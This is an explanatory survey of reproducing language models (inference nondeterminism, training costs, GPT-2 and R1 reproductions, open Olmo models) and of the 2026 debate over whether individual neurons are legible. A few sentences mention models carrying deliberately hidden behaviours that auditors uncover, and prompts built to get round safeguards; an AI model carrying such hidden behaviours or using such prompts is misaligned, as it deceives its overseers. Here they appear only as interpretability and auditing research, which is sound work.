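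A model can answer the same prompt differently depending on how many other people are using the server at that moment, because the server processes their requests together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the program splits long sums into different blocks for different numbers of requests, which changes the rounding. Many engineers had thought that the order of additions varied because a graphics card does thousands of calculations at once and they finish at unpredictable times. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is not the main reason. Its post, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), explains that a model's answer usually involves no additions whose order depends on which calculation finishes first.

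The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ too. In a test reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines sent one model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". In total, the model produced 80 different answers.

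The company then rewrote the operations that add up long lists of numbers so that they always add in the same order, however many requests the server is handling. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS has since built the method into SGLang, its program for running language models. Using a fixed order is slower, by about 34% according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page by Morph, which sells code-editing models.

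The variation therefore came from how servers divide their work, and engineers could remove it without knowing anything about what the model had learned. Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves can repeat a run exactly if they control the order in which numbers are added, though a different graphics card or software version may still round differently.

### How much arithmetic training needs

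Training takes much more computing than running. A common rule of thumb is that it needs about

6 × parameters × training tokens

operations, where an operation is one multiplication or one addition. To process a token, the program multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the product to a total, which makes two operations per parameter. Backpropagation then calculates how the loss changes with each parameter, and also how it changes with each number that came into the layer, so that the layer before can do the same. Each of these costs about as much as the first pass, which adds four more operations. The rule leaves out the comparisons that attention heads make between tokens, a small part of the total for short texts. For a model like Ergo, the rule counts only the parameters that each token uses.

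GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters. Training it on 10 billion tokens takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ operations (6 × 124 million × 10 billion). A gaming graphics card that manages 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly half the rated maximum of an RTX 5090 for this kind of arithmetic, would finish in about 21 hours.

Smaller machines can also train GPT-2, but more slowly. *Llm.🔥*, a rewrite of the GPT-2 training program in the programming language Mojo, processed about 30,000 tokens per second on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop machine. At that speed, 10 billion tokens would take just under four days.

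The same gaming card would be hopeless for a frontier model.

| Training run | Operations | Time on one gaming card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 10 billion tokens | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 21 hours |
| A model with 3.8 billion parameters, 65 billion tokens | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 6 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 11,500 years |
| A run of 10²⁷ operations | 10²⁷ | 317,000 years |

Developers of closed models don't publish their figures, but 10²⁷ operations is plausible for a current frontier training run. These times also assume that the model fits on the card. For each parameter, training has to store not only the value itself but also its gradient (how the error changes with that parameter), a more precise copy and two running averages that set the size of the next step. A standard setup needs 16 bytes per parameter, or 2 GB for GPT-2 small and 560 GB for a model with 35 billion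 parameters. A card that comfortably runs the larger model therefore can't train it from scratch.

### Retraining GPT-2

Outsiders have retrained models like GPT-2 many times. The best-known attempts are by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran Tesla's AI work. In May 2024 his program llm.c, about 4,000 lines of code, trained GPT-2 small in 90 minutes on a server with eight Nvidia A100 data-centre cards (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). The rule of thumb implies that each card did about 170 trillion operations per second, a little over half its rated maximum, so the rule fits this run well. Later that year Karpathy trained the largest version of GPT-2, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in 24 hours for $672 (Tom's Hardware, *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*).

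Karpathy's next project, *nanochat* (2025), covers every stage from raw text to a working chatbot. A run counts as successful when the model beats the largest GPT-2's average score on a set of 22 tests. Beating that score on a server with eight H100s, a newer Nvidia card, took 3.04 hours in January 2026 and 2.02 hours in March. The last improvement, a change to the training text, cut the time by about a quarter. The same program runs on a single H100 with nearly identical results, but takes eight times as long.

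| Date | Model | Hardware | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Largest GPT-2, by OpenAI | 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| May 2024 | GPT-2 small, with llm.c | 8 A100s | 90 minutes | $20 |
| 2024 | Largest GPT-2, with llm.c | 8 H100s | 24 hours | $672 |
| January 2026 | nanochat model as good as the largest GPT-2 | 8 H100s | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| March 2026 | nanochat model as good as the largest GPT-2 | 8 H100s | 2.02 hours | $48 |

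Individuals can now go well beyond GPT-2. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes training a model with 3.8 billion parameters in 43 hours on eight rented B200s, an even newer card. Vergnes wrote the code in the evenings and debugged it on an RTX 5090 before renting the server. The model scored 0.384 on the same set of tests, compared with 0.2565 for the largest GPT-2.

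All of these models are very weak by current standards. Karpathy compares a conversation with his GPT-2-level model to talking to a kindergartener. The models are reproductions only in the sense that they perform as well as GPT-2. OpenAI never released its training text, so Karpathy trained on other web pages, and nanochat also changed the network's design.

A contest called modded-nanogpt takes this much further. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* explains that contestants use eight H100 GPUs to reach a fixed loss on unseen web text as fast as possible, with at most 124 million parameters active for each token. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token, averaged over the text. The target is 3.28, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 3.8%, since e^(−3.28) ≈ 0.038.

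The record has fallen from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 6.7 seconds on 28 October 2026. Karpathy gives the price of renting such a server as $24 an hour, so 6.7 seconds costs less than 5 cents. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the changes behind the records since January 2025. Contestants deleted the first MLP layer and then the first attention layer, changed how training adjusts the weights, and used less precise arithmetic where it did no harm.

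Brunborg's own record, which cut the time from 39.9 seconds, relies instead on a lookup table. The server's ordinary processors build it while the graphics cards train the network, recording which tokens followed each sequence of tokens in 37 billion tokens of training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This is a clever way to reach the target, but much of the improvement comes from the table and not from a better network, so the 6.7 seconds shouldn't be read as the time it takes to reproduce GPT-2 small.

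### Reproducing a reasoning model

GPT-2 is an old model, so reproducing a recent method is a better test of what outsiders can do. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to work through problems in writing before it answers. DeepSeek published the weights and a description of the method, but not the training data or the code.

In the central step, the model attempts the same problem several times and a program checks the answers, so nobody has to write out correct reasoning for the model to copy. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. Each right answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes attempts with positive values more likely and those with negative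 values less likely.

Within days, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, got this to work on a model with 3 billion parameters for under $30. Their project, TinyZero, used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to try combinations, check them and start again. In February 2025 another Berkeley project, DeepScaleR, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems for about $4,500, using 3,800 hours of A100 time. Its score on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from 28.8% to 43.1%.

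TinyZero is good evidence that DeepSeek's published description was enough to get the method working, at least on a narrow task. DeepScaleR is weaker evidence, because it started from a small model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's answers. Neither project reproduced R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started the Open R1 project to rebuild the missing data and code.

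Training on another model's answers can copy abilities without access to that model's weights. Epoch AI's data include three models built on the same 32-billion-parameter network from the Chinese company Alibaba. The ordinary version scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, and a version that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scored 62%. The third, s1-32B, scored 59.6% after researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained it on 1,000 worked solutions from one of Google's closed models. That training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The copying took so little computing because the Alibaba network had already learned most of what it needed, and the new training mainly taught it to reason at greater length with that knowledge.

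### Models with nothing held back

Some developers publish their models in full. Since February 2024, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, has released its OLMo models with their weights, training data, code and checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved at intervals during training). Olmo 3, released in November 2025, has versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

The checkpoints are particularly useful for studying how networks learn. Nanda and colleagues watched circuits form in their small network, and outsiders can use the checkpoints to do the same in a real language model without paying to train it.

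Most people still cannot retrain one of these models. The larger Olmo 3 was trained on more than 5 trillion tokens, which took at least 6 × 32 billion × 5 trillion, or about 10²⁴, operations. One gaming card would need about 300 years. Vergnes's rented server, at the same speed and price as before, would need about three years and more than $600,000. A university or a company could afford that, and would use more servers to finish sooner.

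### What outsiders cannot reproduce

Whether outsiders can rebuild a model depends on what its developer has published and on how much computing they can afford.

| What the developer publishes | Example | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Access through a website or programming interface | Claude Fable 5.2 | Ask questions, and study or imitate the answers |
| The weights | Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-R1 | Also run, inspect and alter the model |
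| The weights, data, code and checkpoints | Olmo 3 | Also repeat the training, if they can pay for it |

Nobody outside the company that developed a closed model can ablate its neurons or patch its activations. Outsiders also lack the training data and most of the training recipe, such as how the developer chose and mixed the data and how it ordered the training stages.

Some secret training recipes may not stay secret for long, because others can rediscover them, and AI systems now do some of this work. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* describes 153 runs in which 18 models tried, without human help, to improve the training method in a version of the modded-nanogpt contest. The best model, Claude Fable 5, closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. But the contest uses tiny networks and, as *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* notes, doesn't capture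 effects that depend on scale. A trick that helps a network with 124 million parameters may do nothing for one with a trillion, and outsiders can't afford to test it at that size.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is ten million times what Vergnes spent. The comparison exaggerates the difference in training costs, since Anthropic's total also covers serving customers and running experiments. Even so, if Anthropic published all its data and code, only a few other companies and perhaps some governments could repeat the training.

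This limit applies more to the newest models than to any fixed level of ability. Karpathy calculates that the cost of matching the largest GPT-2 fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold per year (quoted in Willison, 2026). If the cost of today's frontier models fell at the same rate, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $1.6 million in seven years, though more advanced models would presumably exist by then.

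### Why a copy is not an explanation

Retraining a network takes some skill but doesn't require knowing what the weights do. Anyone who rents a server and runs Karpathy's script can have a model as good as GPT-2 in about two hours, without learning how it predicts the next word. People who call networks opaque accept that they can be retrained, but doubt that anyone can explain what the copy does.

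Matching a score is especially weak evidence that two models work alike. A model can reach the contest's overall target loss of 3.28 either without hints or with hints from a lookup table of what came next in other text. Brunborg's test text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and the Book of Revelation that appear only a few times in the 37 billion tokens used to build the table. On these passages, a model without hints has a loss of between 3.4 and 4.6, so it gives the correct next token a probability of about 1% to 3%. With hints, the loss is between 0.03 and 0.19, a probability of about 83% to 97%.

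Successful retraining shows that the published ingredients are enough to produce the ability. It also lets researchers change one ingredient at a time. When nanochat's training text changed, for example, the model reached GPT-2's level sooner. This shows that the text matters, but researchers would have to look inside both versions to find out what the network learned differently. Comparing separately trained networks in this way can also show whether they learn the same features.

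Replicating a network is evidence of understanding when the replica is built from an explanation of how the original works. Olah and colleagues rebuilt curve detectors by hand, and the rebuilt detectors would have failed if their account of the originals had been badly wrong. Running a downloaded copy of the same network would not have tested that account, because the copy would have detected curves either way.

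## Whether the parts of a large network are legible or tangled

Anyone with a copy of a network can look at its neurons one at a time and try to say what each does. If that worked for most neurons, researchers could explain a large model through parts that each make sense. For several years, much of the field believed that it would not work. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped establish that belief publicly gave it up. Researchers now disagree mainly about what makes a neuron count as legible.

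### Neurons with unrelated jobs

A well-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives a more extreme example, a neuron in a small language model at Anthropic that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

A neuron like this might still track a single property that people had overlooked, such as the sleekness of both cats and cars. *What are polysemantic neurons* describes how researchers tested such ideas. They generated many images that strongly excited the neuron and looked for other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. They found only cats and cars, which suggested that the neuron responded to two separate things rather than one shared property.

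### Three features in two dimensions

The usual explanation for such neurons was superposition. A case with three overlapping features stored in only two numbers is small enough to work through by hand.

Give each feature a direction in the plane, 120° from the other two:

- Feature 1 is (1, 0).
- Feature 2 is (−0.5, 0.87).
- Feature 3 is (−0.5, −0.87).

To store an input, the network adds up the directions of the features that are present. To check for a feature, it multiplies each stored number by the corresponding number in that feature's direction, adds the products and applies ReLU. If only feature 1 is present, the stored numbers are (1, 0). The sums for the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns the negative sums into 0.

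| Features present | Results before ReLU | Results after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when one feature is present, weakly when two are, and not at all when all three are. Its usefulness therefore depends on how rare the features are. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 3 inputs out of 10,000. A network that instead used one number for feature 1, the other for feature 2 and none for feature 3 would be wrong on about 1 input in 100. If each feature were present half the time, both arrangements would fail on half of the inputs. Bricken and colleagues report that in their earlier work on toy models, superposition could likewise arise in training when the useful features were rare.

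A space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more directions than dimensions, with nearly all of them almost at right angles to each other, so any two features can overlap much less than in this example.

Neither of the two stored numbers stands for a feature. The first is positive for feature 1 and negative for features 2 and 3, so someone who studied it alone would see it respond to three unrelated things. If large networks work like this, features share a neuron almost by accident, and a researcher has to separate them before studying anything else.

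### Separating features with a second network

Bricken and colleagues tried to do this with a sparse autoencoder, which takes in a network's activations and tries to reproduce them. In between, it has to express them as a sum of a few items from a long list of directions. For a set of activations x, it calculates

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ) for each feature i,

and then rebuilds the activations as

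x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here fᵢ is how strongly feature i is active and dᵢ is its direction. Training sets the directions and all the other constants by minimising the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the fᵢ.

The penalty is necessary because a list with more directions than dimensions allows many ways to write the same activations. In the example above, the stored numbers (1, 0) equal one unit of feature 1. They also equal two units of feature 1 plus one each of features 2 and 3, because the three directions sum to zero. The amounts add up to 1 in the first description and 4 in the second, so the penalty favours the first.

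Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, collected over 8 billion tokens. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the researchers mostly studied one with 4,096. One of its features was active on DNA sequences, and ablating it made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed. No single neuron matched this feature, and DNA made up only a tiny part of what the most similar neuron responded to. When the researchers replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the benefit it got from the layer.

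The remedy can require a very large autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues calculate that one with 100 features per neuron, for a single layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters. The autoencoder also only approximates the network, so researchers cannot easily tell whether a feature belongs to the network or to the autoencoder. Neel Nanda, who repeated the experiment on another one-layer model, found that only 4% of the features corresponded well to a single neuron and another 4% to between two and ten. The remaining 92% were spread over many neurons. Superposition would produce this spread, but so would an autoencoder that divided the network's activity in ways the network does not use.

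### The low scores of 2023

For the same paper, one of the researchers scored neurons and features on a scale of 0 to 14, without knowing which were which. Points depended on how confident the scorer was in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the texts that activated the neuron or feature and its effect on the next token. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant the scorer could not even form a hypothesis.

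OpenAI's study of the same year, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, covered every neuron in GPT-2. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, and the researchers scored it by how well a model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, puts the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7% by the project's most generous measure. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), which Christopher Potts of Stanford University co-wrote, found high error rates even among the explanations that had scored best.

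Other measures had given much higher figures. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes earlier work at Anthropic in which people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of the neurons in an ordinary model, and for 60% after a change to the activation function. Part of the difference comes from which examples the scorers looked at. Bricken and colleagues say their previous work had concentrated on the inputs that activate a neuron most, where many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to only one thing. In 2023 they therefore sampled evenly across the whole range of activation strengths, so the same neuron could pass the earlier test and fail the later one.

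### The old examples reread

Cammarata also helped describe InceptionV1's neurons and circuits in *Zoom In*. In October 2026, by then at the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best-known examples.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an MIT Technology Review interview, reports a new reading in which the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts. This is plausible, but it has to be reconciled with the earlier experiments. The tests with snakes and ferrets were about sleekness, so they don't tell us whether the neuron responds to V shapes. But if the V is all that matters, other objects with the right V should also activate the neuron, and the researchers who generated images for it reported only cats and cars.

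Cammarata also corrects the account of the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In InceptionV1, a neuron that detects cars feeds into a group of neurons that mostly detect dogs. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah took this to mean that the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. Without a later neuron to recover "car", storing it this way achieves nothing, so the example does not show superposition. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

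The essay's strongest evidence is an experiment on InceptionV1, whose original version had almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, adding ordinary design improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. By Cammarata's count, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were then easy to interpret. If the neurons had been tangled because the network had too few of them, they should have stayed tangled in a network of the same size.

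Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. Under the superposition hypothesis, one would expect the small network to combine cars with something unrelated in one neuron.

An older, less encouraging argument is that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of text, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but must split its probability among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is on for A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore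 favours a neuron that responds to both A and B, even if they are unrelated. When Bricken's group built models in which neurons usually activated one at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons were still polysemantic. Cammarata may be right that superposition is the wrong explanation, but neurons could still mix unrelated things for another reason, so showing that they mostly don't requires separate evidence.

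### One main job per pole

Cammarata instead proposes "recursive generalization". In this account, a neuron adds new responses during training that grow out of the ones it already has. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to two unrelated things.

In most current language models, a neuron computes two numbers from its input and multiplies them. One acts as a gate and is either close to zero or positive, while the other can have either sign. The product can therefore be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others. Cammarata counts each sign separately, as a pole. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. Another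 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

This way of counting makes neurons look more single-purpose than they are, because a neuron with one job at each pole has two jobs. Cammarata also says that the percentage depends on the threshold for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines, and whether that is one job or three is partly a matter of taste. Cammarata included the figure because early readers wanted a rough number, but warns against relying on it too heavily.

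The two studies used different networks, tools and standards, so the jump from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure how much more legible models have become.

A more serious worry is that recursive generalization could explain almost any combination of responses. Given enough intermediate steps, an imaginative person can connect any two topics, and "iy" and "do it yourself" would look like an arbitrary pair to someone who didn't know the step between them. But the hypothesis, unlike superposition, makes a claim about how responses develop during training. If it is right, researchers who save copies of a network as it trains should see each new response appear alongside an old one. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, followed the least legible neurons that could be found, and reports that they grew in this way.

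### Predicting when a neuron will fire

A description of a neuron is more convincing if someone can use it to predict what the neuron does next. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, attempted this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion paper that Goodfire published in November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model. Each MLP layer in such a model has many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token.

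They first tested how many neurons matter at any one moment. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts to zero, and the loss rose by 2.9%. If a model's loss were 2, it would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its rare strong activations, roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% of its range.

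Next they traced which earlier parts of the model drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, grouped the neuron's activations by these connections, and called the groups modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. This is a better way to count a neuron's functions than judging whether the texts that activate it look alike, because it depends on how the network uses the neuron.

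Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model used the description to decide whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the network in place of the real ones repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that any such repair could achieve.
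- A model used the description to write new text, and this made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first result is the least impressive because random passages rarely mention Colorado, so even a vague description such as "places in the American West" would separate them from passages that activate the Colorado neuron. A harder test would use passages about Utah. Even 95% accuracy does not make a description reliable in use. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the second model is right about 95% of passages of either kind. Among 1,000 passages, it would flag about 51, of which only one would activate the neuron.

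The other two tests are harder to pass with a vague description. Repairing the damage requires getting the strength right at each token, and the results on new texts show that the descriptions hold beyond the examples the agents started from. Still, the remaining 27% means that the descriptions miss a good deal of what even the strong activations do. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", so the paper's conclusion is more cautious than the title of Cammarata's essay.

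### What a neuron adds to the model

Most studies examine what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*, a two-part study published in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic examined what a neuron contributes when it fires. An MLP neuron always adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so each neuron has only one list to interpret. In Part 1, they translated these lists into vocabulary with the Jacobian lens, a recent method.

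One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, so its effect is consistent even though it looks polysemantic when judged by what activates it. An automated description based on when the neuron fires did not mention "John".

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so most facts are not stored in a single neuron. Most of the neurons involved represented something related to the fact.

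The 1% measures something different from Goodfire's 90%, so it isn't necessarily a stronger result. The John neuron counts as clean here because its effect is simple, although nobody could use it to tell whether a text is about computer security or the Bible. People need to know a neuron's effect to change the model's answers, but they need to know what activates it to monitor the model for particular subjects.

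In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text and to steer a model's behaviour. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model through extra training. These results are good evidence that many neuron descriptions are accurate enough to use, at least for neurons chosen because they look suitable.

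### Larger models use more neurons

Goodfire's figures on weak activations come from one model. Later in November, an independent group, inneratom-ai (2026), tested 23 open-weight models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* reports how many neurons per token the group had to keep in each model to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

In all four families of "dense" models, which use every neuron for every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons in total, so it still needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

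| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These shares are well above Goodfire's 7.8%, partly because of how Goodfire counted. Its model has one expert that is active for every token, and Tigges and colleagues left that expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. When the neurons to keep were chosen from a single pool, 12% were enough.

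The group also suggests that routing may make neurons in mixture-of-experts models look unusually clean. The router decides which tokens each expert receives, so a neuron may seem selective only because its expert rarely receives any others. In two such models, the group sorted the same tokens into clusters with a standard statistical method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It has not yet run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

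The study counts neurons but does not interpret them, so it does not contradict the claim that individual neurons are legible. Even if they are, someone who spent five seconds reading the description of each of 286,000 neurons would need about ten working weeks to get through a single token.

Explaining one behaviour may take only about a hundred legible parts, though a model needs hundreds of thousands to predict text of every kind. Earlier in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject, as in "the keys are" and "the key is". In another test, the model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons handled separate steps, such as finding the state, and the researchers could change the answer by altering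 them. They also found that circuits made of neurons could be as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features, which removes one of the main reasons for preferring the features.

### The choice of texts

These results all depend on the texts that researchers ran through the model. A neuron that seems to be about Colorado in encyclopedia articles might do something else in computer code. Shone and Dunlap mention a 2021 study that found that explanations of neurons changed with the dataset.

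In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) argues that this matters most for safety, because worrying behaviour tends to appear in unusual situations. The writer would like to see Goodfire's methods tested on invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, rare tokens known to make models behave oddly, the instructions that developers give their own models, and prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The writer also proposes a standard, that people should learn more from an explanation of a model's internals than they could from reading the prompt.

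The standard is good, but a description like "fires on text about Colorado" rarely meets it. Goodfire's third test partly answers the objection, because the agents wrote texts outside the original collection. But they wrote them to match the description. Such texts can confirm that a neuron responds to Colorado, but are unlikely to reveal what else it responds to.

### Weak activations and combinations of neurons

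The first reactions to Cammarata's essay came before the companion paper. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Potts thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected to the impression the essay gives the public.

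Potts's description was fair to the essay, a self-described working hypothesis. It was less fair to the evidence available a month later, when two groups had tested descriptions of neurons by intervening on models. The complaint that the underlying problems remain holds up better, and Cammarata partly concedes it, saying it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

The most obvious omission is weak activations, since Goodfire's descriptions cover only a neuron's strong responses. The case for ignoring the weak ones is that removing them all raises the loss by only 2.9%, averaged over many tokens. If the loss is about 2, the average would be the same if the loss stayed unchanged on 99 tokens out of 100 and rose by 5.8 on the other, making the correct token there about 330 times less probable. There is no reason to think the damage is that concentrated, but weak activations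 could still be essential in rare cases, which are the ones Hendrycks and Hiscott expect any short explanation to miss.

Combinations of neurons are harder to analyse. When the John neuron fires, the model must use what else is active to tell the saint from the software, and a list of what each neuron does would not include that information. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* looked for combinations by training simple classifiers to recognise a feature from a limited number of neurons and varying the limit. Some features had a neuron of their own, but in early layers classifiers using several neurons often did much better than those using only one. With 286,000 neurons in use for a token, there are about 41 billion pairs, too many to check one by one, and even more larger groups.

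### Connections through a narrow channel

Even if every neuron had one clear job, the connections between neurons might be misleading. These connections run through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than an MLP layer has neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream, where compression is needed much more, and not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons while the older theory is right about the residual stream.

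In the example with three features, storing feature 1 alone gave −0.5 for features 2 and 3 before ReLU. These negative values are only a by-product of fitting three directions into two dimensions, but someone who worked out the connections from the weights would find that feature 1 suppresses the other two, and might look for a purpose.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), from Anthropic, examines such connections in a one-layer transformer. It defines an interference weight as a connection that links two interpretable parts but is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, had found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues score each connection by how much it affects the output and whether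 the effect helps, hoping to remove the interference and leave the circuits that the model relies on. They wrote in August, before Cammarata's essay, and assumed that neurons are polysemantic, but the same problem would arise with perfectly legible parts.

### Attention

Attention heads contain no neurons, so the percentages for neurons don't apply to them. In the standard transformer design, an attention layer has half as many parameters as the MLP layer that follows it. Only attention heads move information from one token to another. A neuron that fires on "Texas" may show that the model has computed which state Dallas is in, but activity in that neuron can't show how the information reached the token where the model gives its answer.

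Bricken and colleagues suspected in 2023 that attention layers might have their own superposition problem, but said that nobody had yet established a clear example. Legible neurons would not solve this problem, since some circuits, such as Elhage and colleagues' circuit for continuing repeated text, contain no neurons.

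## Whether explanations of large models survive testing and repetition

People who can interpret the separate parts of a network must still work out how those parts combine to produce an answer. Researchers have done this for some answers from large commercial models and have checked their explanations by altering the models' activations. Other researchers have found that several popular tests of explanations are too easy, because networks with random weights also pass them.

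### How one model adds 36 and 59

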